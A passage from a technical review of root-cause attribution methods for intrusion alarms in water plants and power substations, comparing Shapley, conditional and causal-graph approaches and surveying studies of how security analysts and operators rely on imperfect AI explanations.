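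The method's real-world example is a river station in England just below the point where three rivers meet. The flow there is the sum of the three upstream flows plus whatever enters in between, so the equation did not have to be learned from data. The method attributed four extreme days in March 2019 mainly to the upstream flows. No independent record of the causes exists, so the only support for this answer is that it fits the raw data and common sense.

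Currents at a busbar, the conductor where several lines meet, obey a similar sum, provided the readings are simultaneous and include phase. A utility could therefore write some of its equations from physics. A forged reading would break the sum, but the utility couldn't tell from the sum alone which reading is false.

### Comparing an alarm with similar normal periods

*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, by Mishra, Patil and colleagues, needs no causal graph. To judge one sensor, the method looks for normal periods in which all the other sensors behaved much as they do now. It then replaces the sensor's readings with those from the similar periods and checks how far the anomaly score falls:

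φ_j = (1/K) · Σ_k [ f(W) − f(W with sensor j's readings taken from period k) ]

W is the window of readings that set off the alarm, f is the detector, and K is the number of similar periods, three in the main experiments. Raw distances between windows of 51 sensors are noisy, so the software first compresses each window to eight or ten numbers and uses those to search for similar periods.

The formula replaces one sensor at a time and leaves the others as they were, so it covers only the orders in which that sensor comes last, whereas a full Shapley average covers every order. In the toy detector with the unfamiliar sender, the three falls in score add up to 1.6 instead of 1.0. The problem is worse when either of two false readings would be enough to set off the alarm. Correcting one leaves the score unchanged, so both get zero, but a Shapley average would split the credit between them.

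Mishra and colleagues also prove a limit on how far this conditional credit can differ from a marginal one that takes the replacement readings from any normal period:

|φ_cond − φ_marg| ≤ L · W₁

L is the most the score can change per unit of change in the sensor's readings. W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance the sensor's values must move for their overall distribution to match their distribution under present conditions. Suppose a line carries 100 amperes half the time and 500 the other half, and the other sensors' readings imply that it should now carry 500. Half the values must move by 400 amperes, so W₁ is 200 amperes. If the score changes by at most 0.002 per ampere, the two credits differ by at most 0.4.

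The proof treats the gap as a bias of the marginal version, but the inequality is symmetric, so it doesn't show which version is right. It also gives no useful limit for detectors made of decision trees, whose scores jump at thresholds.

### Why this does not contradict the case for marginal values

The main argument for marginal values was that conditional ones can credit a feature the detector ignores. Mishra and colleagues' formula cannot do that, because replacing the readings of a sensor the detector ignores never changes the score, wherever the replacements come from.

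The two baselines also answer different questions. A marginal baseline tests how the detector reacts to this reading compared with an ordinary one. A conditional baseline tests whether the reading is out of line with the other sensors. The burst detector and the mismatch detector from the theory section show the difference when we replace one feature at a time:

| Alarm | Marginal credit (jump, burst) | Conditional credit (jump, burst) |
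|---|---|---|
| Burst detector, jump followed by a burst | (0, 0.9) | (0, 0) |
| Mismatch detector, jump without a burst | (0.9, 0.1) | (1, 1) |

In the first row, a burst is expected after a jump, so the conditional version flags nothing as abnormal. That helps an operator who wants to rule out a genuine breaker operation, but an engineer debugging the detector still needs the 0.9. In the second row, correcting either feature restores a normal pattern, so the context can't show which one is wrong.

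More sensors can break such a tie. Suppose an attacker forges a breaker's status as "open" while two current sensors on the line both read 400 amperes. The breaker is closed in periods with similar currents, and substituting "closed" makes the whole record normal. Replacing one current reading with zero would leave it in conflict with the other. The forged status therefore gets the most credit for the alarm. An attacker who forges both currents could shift that credit to a correct breaker status.

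### Results on the water plant

On SWaT, Mishra and colleagues report what share of the attacked devices appeared in the top three and the top ten:

| Method | Top three | Top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, neighbours from an autoencoder | 0.537 | 0.694 |
| Conditional, neighbours from a second compression method (UMAP) | 0.481 | 0.638 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.601 |
| AERCA, which learns a causal graph | 0.290 | 0.455 |
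| KernelSHAP | 0.055 | 0.138 |

The tenfold lead over KernelSHAP probably exaggerates the benefit of context. Picking three of the 51 devices at random would score 0.059, so KernelSHAP did no better than chance here, although Fung and colleagues found SHAP clearly better than chance on the same plant. On a second dataset with only ten variables, KernelSHAP scored 0.311 in the top three, compared with 0.30 for chance. Running KernelSHAP with too few samples for such long windows could produce these results. The autoencoder version also beat ShaTS, a fairer comparison, by 0.083 to 0.144 with all five detectors tested.

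Even that lead may not come from conditioning alone, since ShaTS differs in other ways too. The clearest test would run the same formula with similar periods and then with randomly chosen ones. Mishra and colleagues ran this test but show the result only as a pair of heatmaps, in which the conditional version looks cleaner.

The average also combines very good and very bad cases. Over the 36 attacks in the full listing, the autoencoder version ranked all the attacked devices in the top three for 17, only some for 5 and none for 14. When attackers manipulated the chemical sensor AIT504, that sensor got 92.5 percent of the credit.

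Shorter windows worked better, with a top-three score of 0.592 at five time steps and 0.287 at 500. Each explanation took about 22 seconds on a professional graphics card. In another trial, on a blast furnace with more than 100 sensors, engineers confirmed the sensor groups for "nearly all" the anomalies they reviewed, but the paper gives no count.

### A digital twin and a disputed first attack

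A digital twin is a software model that runs alongside a plant and mirrors its state. In *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems*, Homaei, Tarif and colleagues (2025) build one from a causal graph and raise an alarm when a variable departs from the value predicted from its direct causes. They report that it ranked the correct cause first in 78.4 percent of cases on three industrial testbeds, compared with 45.2 percent for SHAP.

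Homaei and colleagues' main example is SWaT's disputed first attack. Their method attributed it to the level sensor LIT101, while SHAP attributed it to the flow meter FIT101. They count LIT101 as correct, but other accounts support the inlet valve MV101. According to *DAICS* (2020), the attack opened a motorised valve for 15 minutes to make a tank overflow, and Mishra and colleagues list Attack 1 with MV101.

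In the plant layout given in *Attack Rules* (2021), the valve and the flow meter are on the tank's inlet and the level sensor is on the tank. When the valve opens, the flow rises before the level does. If the attack targeted the valve, SHAP's answer was one step closer to the cause than the digital twin's.

Homaei and colleagues may have numbered the attacks differently. *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes attack 21 as one in which the attackers fixed LIT101 at 700 mm and kept the inlet valve open for 12 minutes. For that attack, the level sensor would be a correct answer, though not the only one.

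The totals don't match either. *Security in Process* (2019) counts 36 attacks, eight of them on several points at once, while Homaei and colleagues count 41, including 12 "multi-point" ones. Mishra and colleagues' list is numbered up to 41 but skips 5, 9, 12, 15 and 18, which leaves 36. The second example in the digital-twin paper is Attack 15, one of the skipped numbers. The paper states in one place that the full code is available and in another that neither code nor data is public, so outsiders cannot easily check which answers it counted as correct. Until someone does, the 78.4 percent is weak evidence that a causal graph finds manipulated devices better than SHAP.

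### Where the twin's arrows came from

Homaei and colleagues learned most of their graph from data. For each variable, they first chose up to ten candidate parents whose past values carried information about it. They then ran the PC algorithm, a standard method that removes the link between two variables if they are independent when others are held fixed. They set the direction of the links using time order, control logic and physical rules such as "flow affects level".

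They report that 90.8 percent of the arrows they could check obeyed physical constraints, but they had used physical constraints to direct the arrows, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. They also tested the procedure on artificial plants with known graphs and found 87.4 percent of the true arrows. But the artificial version of SWaT had 45 arrows, while the graph they learned for the real plant has 127, so the artificial graph was probably easier to learn.

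The PC algorithm also assumes that no hidden variable affects two measured ones. *Causal-Copilot* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists alternatives, including FCI, which allows hidden causes, and PCMCI, which is designed for time series. The system it describes runs the discovery repeatedly on resampled data, keeps the arrows that recur, and uses a language model to judge the uncertain ones before an expert revises the graph. These checks may remove absurd arrows, but they can still leave plausible arrows that are wrong.

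Learned graphs have produced mixed results on SWaT. Mishra and colleagues tested two other methods, RCD and CIRCA, and neither ranked any attacked device in its top three.

### Avoiding questions the model cannot answer

Even with a correct graph, Budhathoki's method can fail if its equations don't hold under abnormal conditions. Engineers fit the equations to normal data, but the method has to apply them to the alarm. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the method's practical problems, along with its need for a full causal model.

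Suppose the downstream sensor on the feeder cannot read above 120 amperes, but normal currents stay below 100, so the fitted equation is "downstream equals upstream". During a fault, the upstream reading is 300 and the downstream reading is 120. The method infers a downstream noise of 120 − 300 = −180. It then computes what the downstream sensor would have read if the upstream current had been a normal 80, and gets 80 − 180 = −100. That is still abnormal, so correcting the upstream current seems not to help, and the method may wrongly rule it out as the cause.

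Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis Using In-Distribution Interventions*, avoid this by drawing new noise values from the normal range. With an upstream current of 80 and noise near zero, the downstream reading is about 80, which is normal, so the upstream current is identified as the cause. Their method, IDI, accepts a variable as a root cause only if it is abnormal while its parents are normal, and setting it to a normal value removes the anomaly in the flagged variable. If several candidates remain, IDI divides the credit among them with Shapley values.

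A proof shows that the older approach's error can grow with the difference between normal and abnormal conditions, while IDI's error depends mainly on how much the noise usually varies. The older approach can still be more accurate when the equations are right and supported by plentiful data, because it uses the actual noise instead of a typical value.

On PetShop, a benchmark of slowdowns in a cloud service, the methods ranked the true cause first in these proportions of cases:

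| Method | Low latency | High latency | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budhathoki and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| IDI with the older noise estimate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| IDI | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Simple search for abnormal variables upstream | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Comparing the first two rows suggests that much of IDI's gain comes from discarding variables with abnormal parents before any Shapley calculation. The simple search, which uses no equations or Shapley values, does nearly as well. A utility with a reliable graph might therefore get most of the benefit by finding the earliest abnormal variable. The equations mattered more in simulations with irrelevant anomalies elsewhere in the system. When there was one cause and the equations were non-linear, IDI ranked the cause first in all ten runs, the older method did so in three, and the simple search in none.

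IDI assumes that any path to the flagged variable contains at most one root cause, and an attacker can easily violate this assumption. In SWaT's attack 21, the attackers manipulated both a valve and the sensor that measures the tank level, which the valve affects. IDI would discard the level sensor as a root cause because the variables upstream of it were already abnormal.

### Missing arrows, hidden causes and loops

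A missing arrow in the causal graph can reverse a diagnosis. If the feeder's graph lacks the arrow from the upstream sensor to the downstream one, the downstream mechanism gets all 3.38 of the blame and the upstream one gets none. Even when an arrow is correct, the connection it represents can fail during the incident. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) therefore allows connections as well as variables to be root causes.

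Power-grid operators can deliberately change which area a line feeds by opening one breaker and closing another. Equations fitted to the old layout will make the change look like a broken mechanism. Homaei and colleagues acknowledge that their twin assumes a stable structure. A utility could switch to a different graph for each layout, but it learns the layout partly from breaker-status messages, which an attacker can forge.

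Hidden causes that affect several measured variables bias equations learned from data, although Budhathoki and colleagues point out that equations known from physics remain valid. If the root cause itself is hidden, even a perfect method can find only the first measured variables that the cause disturbed. Schkoda and Janzing (2025) call these "observable root causes" in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs*. For example, when an intruder on an engineering workstation opens two breakers, the observable root causes are the two commands that open them.

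Control systems are full of loops. At SWaT, the valve affects the flow, the flow affects the tank level, and the controller closes the valve when the level is high. Budhathoki's method does not allow such a loop unless each variable appears separately at each moment. Schkoda and Janzing handle loops directly and don't need to know the graph. They multiply the abnormal record by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the variables normally vary together:

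ξ = Σ⁻¹ · x

If a disturbance is large enough, only the root causes and their parents should have large entries in ξ. For example, suppose two sensors each have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the first affects the second. A disturbance of 10 at the first sensor produces the record (10, 9), and ξ is (10, 0). The same disturbance at the second sensor produces (0, 10), and ξ is about (−47, 53). Both entries of ξ are large in the second case, but the first sensor's reading is normal, which rules it out as the root cause.

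In a loop, that last step may not work, because every variable on the loop can become abnormal. The method then returns a shortlist of the root cause and its parents on the loop. For a manipulated valve at SWaT, the shortlist would be the valve and the level sensor, and an operator could check both quickly. However, the method's guarantee assumes linear equations, which a valve that switches on and off does not follow.

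Small disturbances are difficult for all these methods. *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024) tested a method that learns its graph first and found that detection was worse when the disturbance was smaller than the ordinary noise. In the later conference version of the work on missing structural knowledge, Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025) add that many methods need several abnormal samples, while a real incident may produce only one.

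Computing time depends on how much can be done in advance. Homaei and colleagues needed 23 minutes to learn their graph but only 12.7 milliseconds per diagnosis. Budhathoki and colleagues' method can calculate exact credits for up to tens of variables within minutes, but larger systems need sampling. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) describes a method that keeps the noise terms but divides the blame using the model's slopes, so it doesn't have to go through all the orders.

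### What a substation already knows about its own structure

The cloud benchmark included a record of which service calls which. Most water-plant studies have no comparable record. Nagalapatti and colleagues recommend using such records because learning a graph from data requires strong, untestable assumptions. A substation's GOOSE subscriptions, which engineers set up in advance, provide similar information. Each subscription is a possible arrow in the graph from the publisher to the subscriber, since the subscriber may act on what it receives. If device B doesn't subscribe to device A's messages, a GOOSE message from A should not directly affect B.

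A subscription list alone does not show what the subscriber does with a message. The protection scheme, the logic that determines when relays trip breakers, can supply that. For a simple overcurrent scheme, the chain is:

high current → relay decides to trip → GOOSE trip message → breaker opens → current falls to zero

The current appears at both ends, which creates another loop, but giving each step its own time removes it. The scheme also provides the equations, so no one would have to learn them from rare faults. Engineers have specified how high the current must be and how quickly the breaker should respond.

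In the masquerade that Alberto and colleagues carried out, the breaker opened as expected after the forged trip message, and the current then fell to zero as expected. The trip message was the first step that broke the rules, because it arrived without a high current. A method based on this graph should therefore attribute the alarm to the message, while SHAP might point to the sequence counter or the zero current. After a genuine short circuit, every step would follow from the one before, and the method would attribute the alarm to the high current at the start. The graph could therefore separate two events that look the same in the GOOSE counters.

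The method would still point to the impersonated relay, because the attacker's device is not on the subscription list. If the relay's own event log records a decision to trip, the relay may be faulty, wrongly set or compromised. If the log records no such decision, the causal chain breaks between the relay and the network, which suggests a forged message. An attacker who also forges the reading of electrical current could make the message look justified, so the method would need a second current measurement that the attacker does not control.

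## Studies of operators: what people do with imperfect explanations

A better method may rank the cause of an alarm higher, but an operator still decides what to do with the ranking. The operator might follow a wrong explanation, ignore a right one, or check either against other evidence. Researchers have studied this mostly with security analysts who protect office networks or sort suspicious e-mail. Control-room staff have different training and face different consequences, so these results are only a rough guide to how they would use explanations.

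### Seven practitioners and a hypothetical display

Fung and colleagues measured how well explanations find manipulated features and asked seven practitioners whether an imperfect list of those features would be useful. One practitioner worked on control systems for power generation and transmission, and another was a security engineer in electric transmission. The others included a consultant and a chief information security officer. All seven had experience with rule-based anomaly detection, and four had used machine-learning detectors.

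Each practitioner saw a sample list for an attack on the SWaT water plant, with the devices ranked by their attribution scores. They then rated how useful lists of different lengths and error rates would be, on a scale from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The error rate, in brackets below, is how often the list omits the manipulated feature.

| Features shown | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
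|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

Seven people gave the five-feature list an average rating of 4.14 when it missed the manipulated feature 10 percent of the time, but 1.57 when it missed the feature half the time. Their combined ratings fell from 29 points to 11. Nobody can lower a rating by more than 4 points, so at least five of the seven must have rated the less accurate list lower. Small differences mean much less, since the gap between 4.29 and 4.43 is equivalent to one person changing a rating by one point.

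Fung and colleagues conclude that operators prefer lists of 10 to 20 features, but the longer lists in their survey usually also had lower error rates. When both had an error rate of 10 percent, the five-feature list scored one point higher than the 20-feature list. A list of all 34 features scored only 2.43, even though it can never omit the right one.

The practitioners gave their best ratings to lists that the study's methods could not produce. For one of the neural networks on SWaT, the high error rates roughly match those of ranking by raw error, and the medium rates match those of the best combination of methods. Fung and colleagues describe that combination as "moderately useful" to operators, but at medium error rates only the 20-feature list reached 3, the score that means "moderately useful".

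Although the study had only seven participants, they raised concerns that a designer should know about. Both participants from the power sector said that operators and organisations would be unlikely to trust a model with a high error rate. One also complained about false alarms that waste staff time, and the other about alerts with too little context to trace a cause.

The ratings don't show what respondents would do during an attack. None of them had to diagnose one, and the researchers told them the error rate, which an operator rarely knows. Someone who says they would distrust a list that is wrong half the time might still follow it when it looks plausible.

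### What analysts want, and how well they explain alarms themselves

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) studied a larger group in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveying 248 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's networks, and interviewing 24. The analysts wanted signs of compromise they could act on, recommended next steps, and context from their own organisation, such as who uses the affected device. They rarely mentioned using graphs of feature contributions, the usual form of a SHAP explanation, when handling live alarms. This suggests that most analysts don't look first for a ranked list of features.

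They were also willing to accept a less accurate system if its explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This could cause trouble with GOOSE alarms, because a list headed by stNum and sqNum looks relevant to a protection engineer even when it points to the wrong device. The sectors Rastogi and colleagues name include banking, government and IT, but not electricity.

Analysts often struggle to explain an alarm even when they judge it correctly. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six cases built from real alarms at their own centre, which monitors industrial controllers as well as office systems. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools, without AI. They judged 60 of 72 alarms correctly, but correctly explained only 22 of those 60. In one case, 11 analysts judged the alarm correctly,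 but only one could say why it was false.

Analysts with more experience or confidence did not give better explanations. The three best analysts compared several log fields and looked devices up in the asset database, which records what each device is for. Others said information was missing when nearly all of it was in the logs or that database. Some just copied the alarm's text into the answer box. They could copy a SHAP list too, and their answer would then look like a diagnosis.

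### Trials in which the advice was sometimes wrong

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that check software, uses the usual terms from research on people for two mistakes with automated advice. An error of commission is following incorrect advice, and an error of omission is missing a problem the system did not flag. With an intrusion detector, an operator could make the first error by acting on a false alarm and the second by missing an attack that the detector treated as harmless.

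The largest trial with security analysts found clear evidence only for the second kind. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested the company's AI agent for sorting e-mails that employees report as possible phishing. Of the 167 analysts, 52 worked without AI, 56 saw the agent's verdict on each e-mail and could open a file with its reasons, and 59 received the e-mails in an order set by the agent but saw neither verdicts nor reasons.

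Each analyst judged 25 e-mails. For two of the e-mails, Bono had reversed the agent's correct verdict and replaced its reasons with plausible but false ones. The table shows how often the analysts were wrong.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts with verdicts and reasons | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly "malicious" | 12% | 18% |
| Correctly "not malicious" | 14% | 35% |
| Wrongly "malicious" | 54% | 48% |
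| Wrongly "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |

A false all-clear nearly tripled the share of malicious e-mails that analysts missed. A false alarm raised their error rate by only 6 percentage points, and Bono concludes that analysts don't "rubber-stamp" the agent's verdicts that an e-mail is malicious. However, each analyst saw only one false alarm, and each group had just over 50 people. The 6-point rise could easily be due to chance, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a drop of about 13 points to a rise of 25.

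Analysts who saw the verdicts spent 53 percent more time on malicious e-mails. Their total time was 11 percent lower, but that difference was not statistically significant. The trial did not report their confidence. It also cannot separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the verdicts, because the same group received both and some analysts may never have opened the file.

Grid operators could make a similar mistake if an explanation makes an attack look routine. If most of the credit for a masquerade goes to the burst of repeats and the fall in line current, the event looks like an ordinary trip. An operator who believes it was one may close the alarm.

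The form of an explanation also affects how well people judge alarms. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students judge simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bars | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
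| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

Rajhans found that written reasons led to the fastest decisions, but that novices trusted them too readily. The study had no group without explanations and did not report results for wrong recommendations separately, so it can't show whether any of the four explanation types it tested protects people from bad advice. None of the four was a ranked list of feature contributions.

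The timing of errors may also matter. In a simulation described in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), some participants met misleading advice early and kept overriding the system even after it improved. Others saw it succeed early and began to accept its advice almost automatically. Participants also accepted advice more often when it was worded assertively rather than cautiously. But Malamas and Koutras also say that all participants saw the same alerts in the same order. If so, everyone met the early errors at the same point, and the two patterns may reflect differences between people more than the order of events. The paper does not report how many people took part, and not all were professional analysts.

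Outside security, over-reliance on automated output seems weaker among experts doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of this over-reliance, known as automation bias, and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four studies without such evidence used domain experts on tasks that fitted their work.

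Wrong advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessed tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, they abandoned a correct first judgement after seeing wrong advice. The rate among cases with wrong advice must have been higher, because the 560 include cases in which the advice was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

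There is little evidence on Shapley explanations in particular. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* collected only self-reports from 15 participants about its SHAP-based detector and left measures of actual reliance for future work. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compares versions of the Shapley value using 3,735 interactions between people and AI, and notes that there is little systematic evidence about how explanation methods serve their users.

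### An operator goes to the wrong relay

In the masquerade described at the start, an attacker opened a breaker with a forged message that carried a relay's name and stNum 2, while the relay continued with stNum 1 and sqNum 56. The detector might raise its alarm at the relay's genuine message, because stNum seems to have gone backwards.

In an invented example, the explanation might credit 0.5 to the change in stNum, 0.3 to the change in sqNum and 0.1 to the time since the last message. Such a list could be perfectly faithful to the detector. The alarm carries the relay's name, so the operator sends a crew to the relay. They find it in good order, with the right settings and sending the correct messages.

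The operator might now decide that the alarm was false and close it. The attacker would still be on the network and could send another command at any time.

The operator might instead conclude that the relay has an intermittent fault and disconnect it. The line would then lose some of its protection. The alarms would also stop, because the detector would no longer receive genuine messages that contradict the forged ones, and the operator could easily take this as proof that the relay was to blame.

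### Checks before acting on the list

Three records could have prevented this mistake. Each distinguishes between explanations for the open breaker that the operator might otherwise confuse.

| Record | Another device forged the message | Relay tripped without a fault | Real short circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet capture | Two sets of counters under one name | One set | One set |
| Relay's event record | No decision to trip | Decision to trip | Decision to trip |
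| Current before the trip, from another instrument | Normal | Normal | High |

The current is the most urgent check, because closing a breaker onto a real short circuit can damage equipment and injure people.

The packet capture shows the forged message with stNum 2 among genuine ones with stNum 1. A relay that has just restarted can also send a lower stNum, but its sqNum would restart near the beginning instead of continuing at 56. The capture alone doesn't show which device sent the forgery, but network switches record the port where each hardware address last appeared. If the relay's address keeps moving between two ports, the port that isn't the relay's own leads towards the attacker's device. An operator should save these records early, because many systems overwrite them.

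The relay's clock has to match the packet capture's clock, or an unrelated earlier trip in the relay's event record could look like the cause. An attacker who controls the relay could also falsify the record.

Once the operator knows which device sent the message, that device's login records and recent configuration changes may show how the attacker got in. Maintenance schedules and switching orders are also worth checking, in case authorised work set off the alarm.

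These checks are weaker when an intruder uses the legitimate control system, as the attackers in Ukraine probably did in late 2022. The packet capture would then show a single, well-formed command. The operator would need to check the control system's command log and ask the account's owner whether they issued the command.

Investigators also need to keep evidence separate from its interpretation. In *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vela and Pellicer (2026) store original data as read-only files with a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change. They treat trained models and SHAP results as derived products. With GOOSE traffic, this would let a second investigator start from the packets without first seeing the SHAP results.

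People are more likely to make such checks when the checks are easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research that reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance.

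A utility could show the packet capture, the relay's event record and an independent current reading beside each alarm, and have the operator enter a first judgement before opening the SHAP list. Nobody seems to have tested such a display in a control room. Some checks will always be slow because a crew may have to drive to the substation.

Software can at least collect the records. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant, used in a working security operations centre, that gathers evidence from several systems and drafts reports but leaves the final decision to analysts. Its designers chose this task after watching analysts spend much of their time on repetitive searches. Experienced analysts could choose to use the assistant over four months. The centre was not at a utility, and the assistant did not provide SHAP credits, but a similar tool could fetch the records in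 the table.

### Official guidance and the missing field study

Government guidance also recommends checking AI output against independent measurements. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The voluntary guidance warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills and lead operators to miss safety problems that the AI missed. It also warns that false alarms add to operators' mental workload and can lead to further mistakes.

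CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors, such as voltage readings. They also advise operators to log the AI's inputs and outputs, compare the number of false alarms with that of real events, and plan for when the AI is wrong. A person should stay involved wherever AI actively controls equipment.

The guidance is more cautious about explanations than many research papers. It encourages operators to ask for clear documentation of how an AI reaches its decisions and to explore tools that make those decisions easier to understand. But it says these tools are meant to help developers understand a model, and calls it an "open question" whether they are adequate for operational technology.

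Subhash Lakshminarayana of the University of Warwick is quoted in the Communications of the ACM article *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* as saying that explainable AI could be a key tool for grid operators. The article covers detectors tested on SWaT data and includes no study of people using the explanations.

Few reports from working control rooms cover AI advice of any kind. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) says that AI decision support in transmission operators' control rooms is "still in its infancy". It describes GridOptions, one of the first such tools in use, which offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded parts of the network but does not explain intrusion alarms.

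No published field study appears to compare SHAP credits with the confirmed causes of alarms on a working grid. A utility could begin one by saving the SHAP list whenever an alarm sounds. Investigators would establish the cause from packets, logs and measurements without seeing the list, since it could influence what they accept as the cause. Someone else would then compare the list with their findings. Because real intrusions are rare, most confirmed causes would be equipment faults, maintenance and wrong settings. The study would therefore mainly measure how often the list sends a crew to the right device in those cases. Most of the evidence about intruders would have to come from planted attacks on a test network.
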